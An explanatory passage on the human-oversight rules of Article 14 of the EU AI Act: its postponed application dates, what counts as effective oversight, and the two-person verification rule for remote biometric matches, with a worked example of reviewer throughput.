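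Article 14 is not yet in application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include remote biometric identification and emotion recognition.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers regulated products and their safety components.

Systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Delays in preparing technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

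The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every step, so monitoring with the power to intervene may be enough for many systems. But someone with hundreds of unread requests probably couldn't oversee a system effectively. The number of runs per expert in a high-risk pipeline therefore matters legally as well as economically.

The rule is much stricter for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each check takes 20 minutes, two experts can clear 24 matches in an eight-hour day, compared with 48 if one check were enough. When the queue grows, the operator has to accept the delay, process fewer cases or find more reviewers, because it can't let matches through unchecked.
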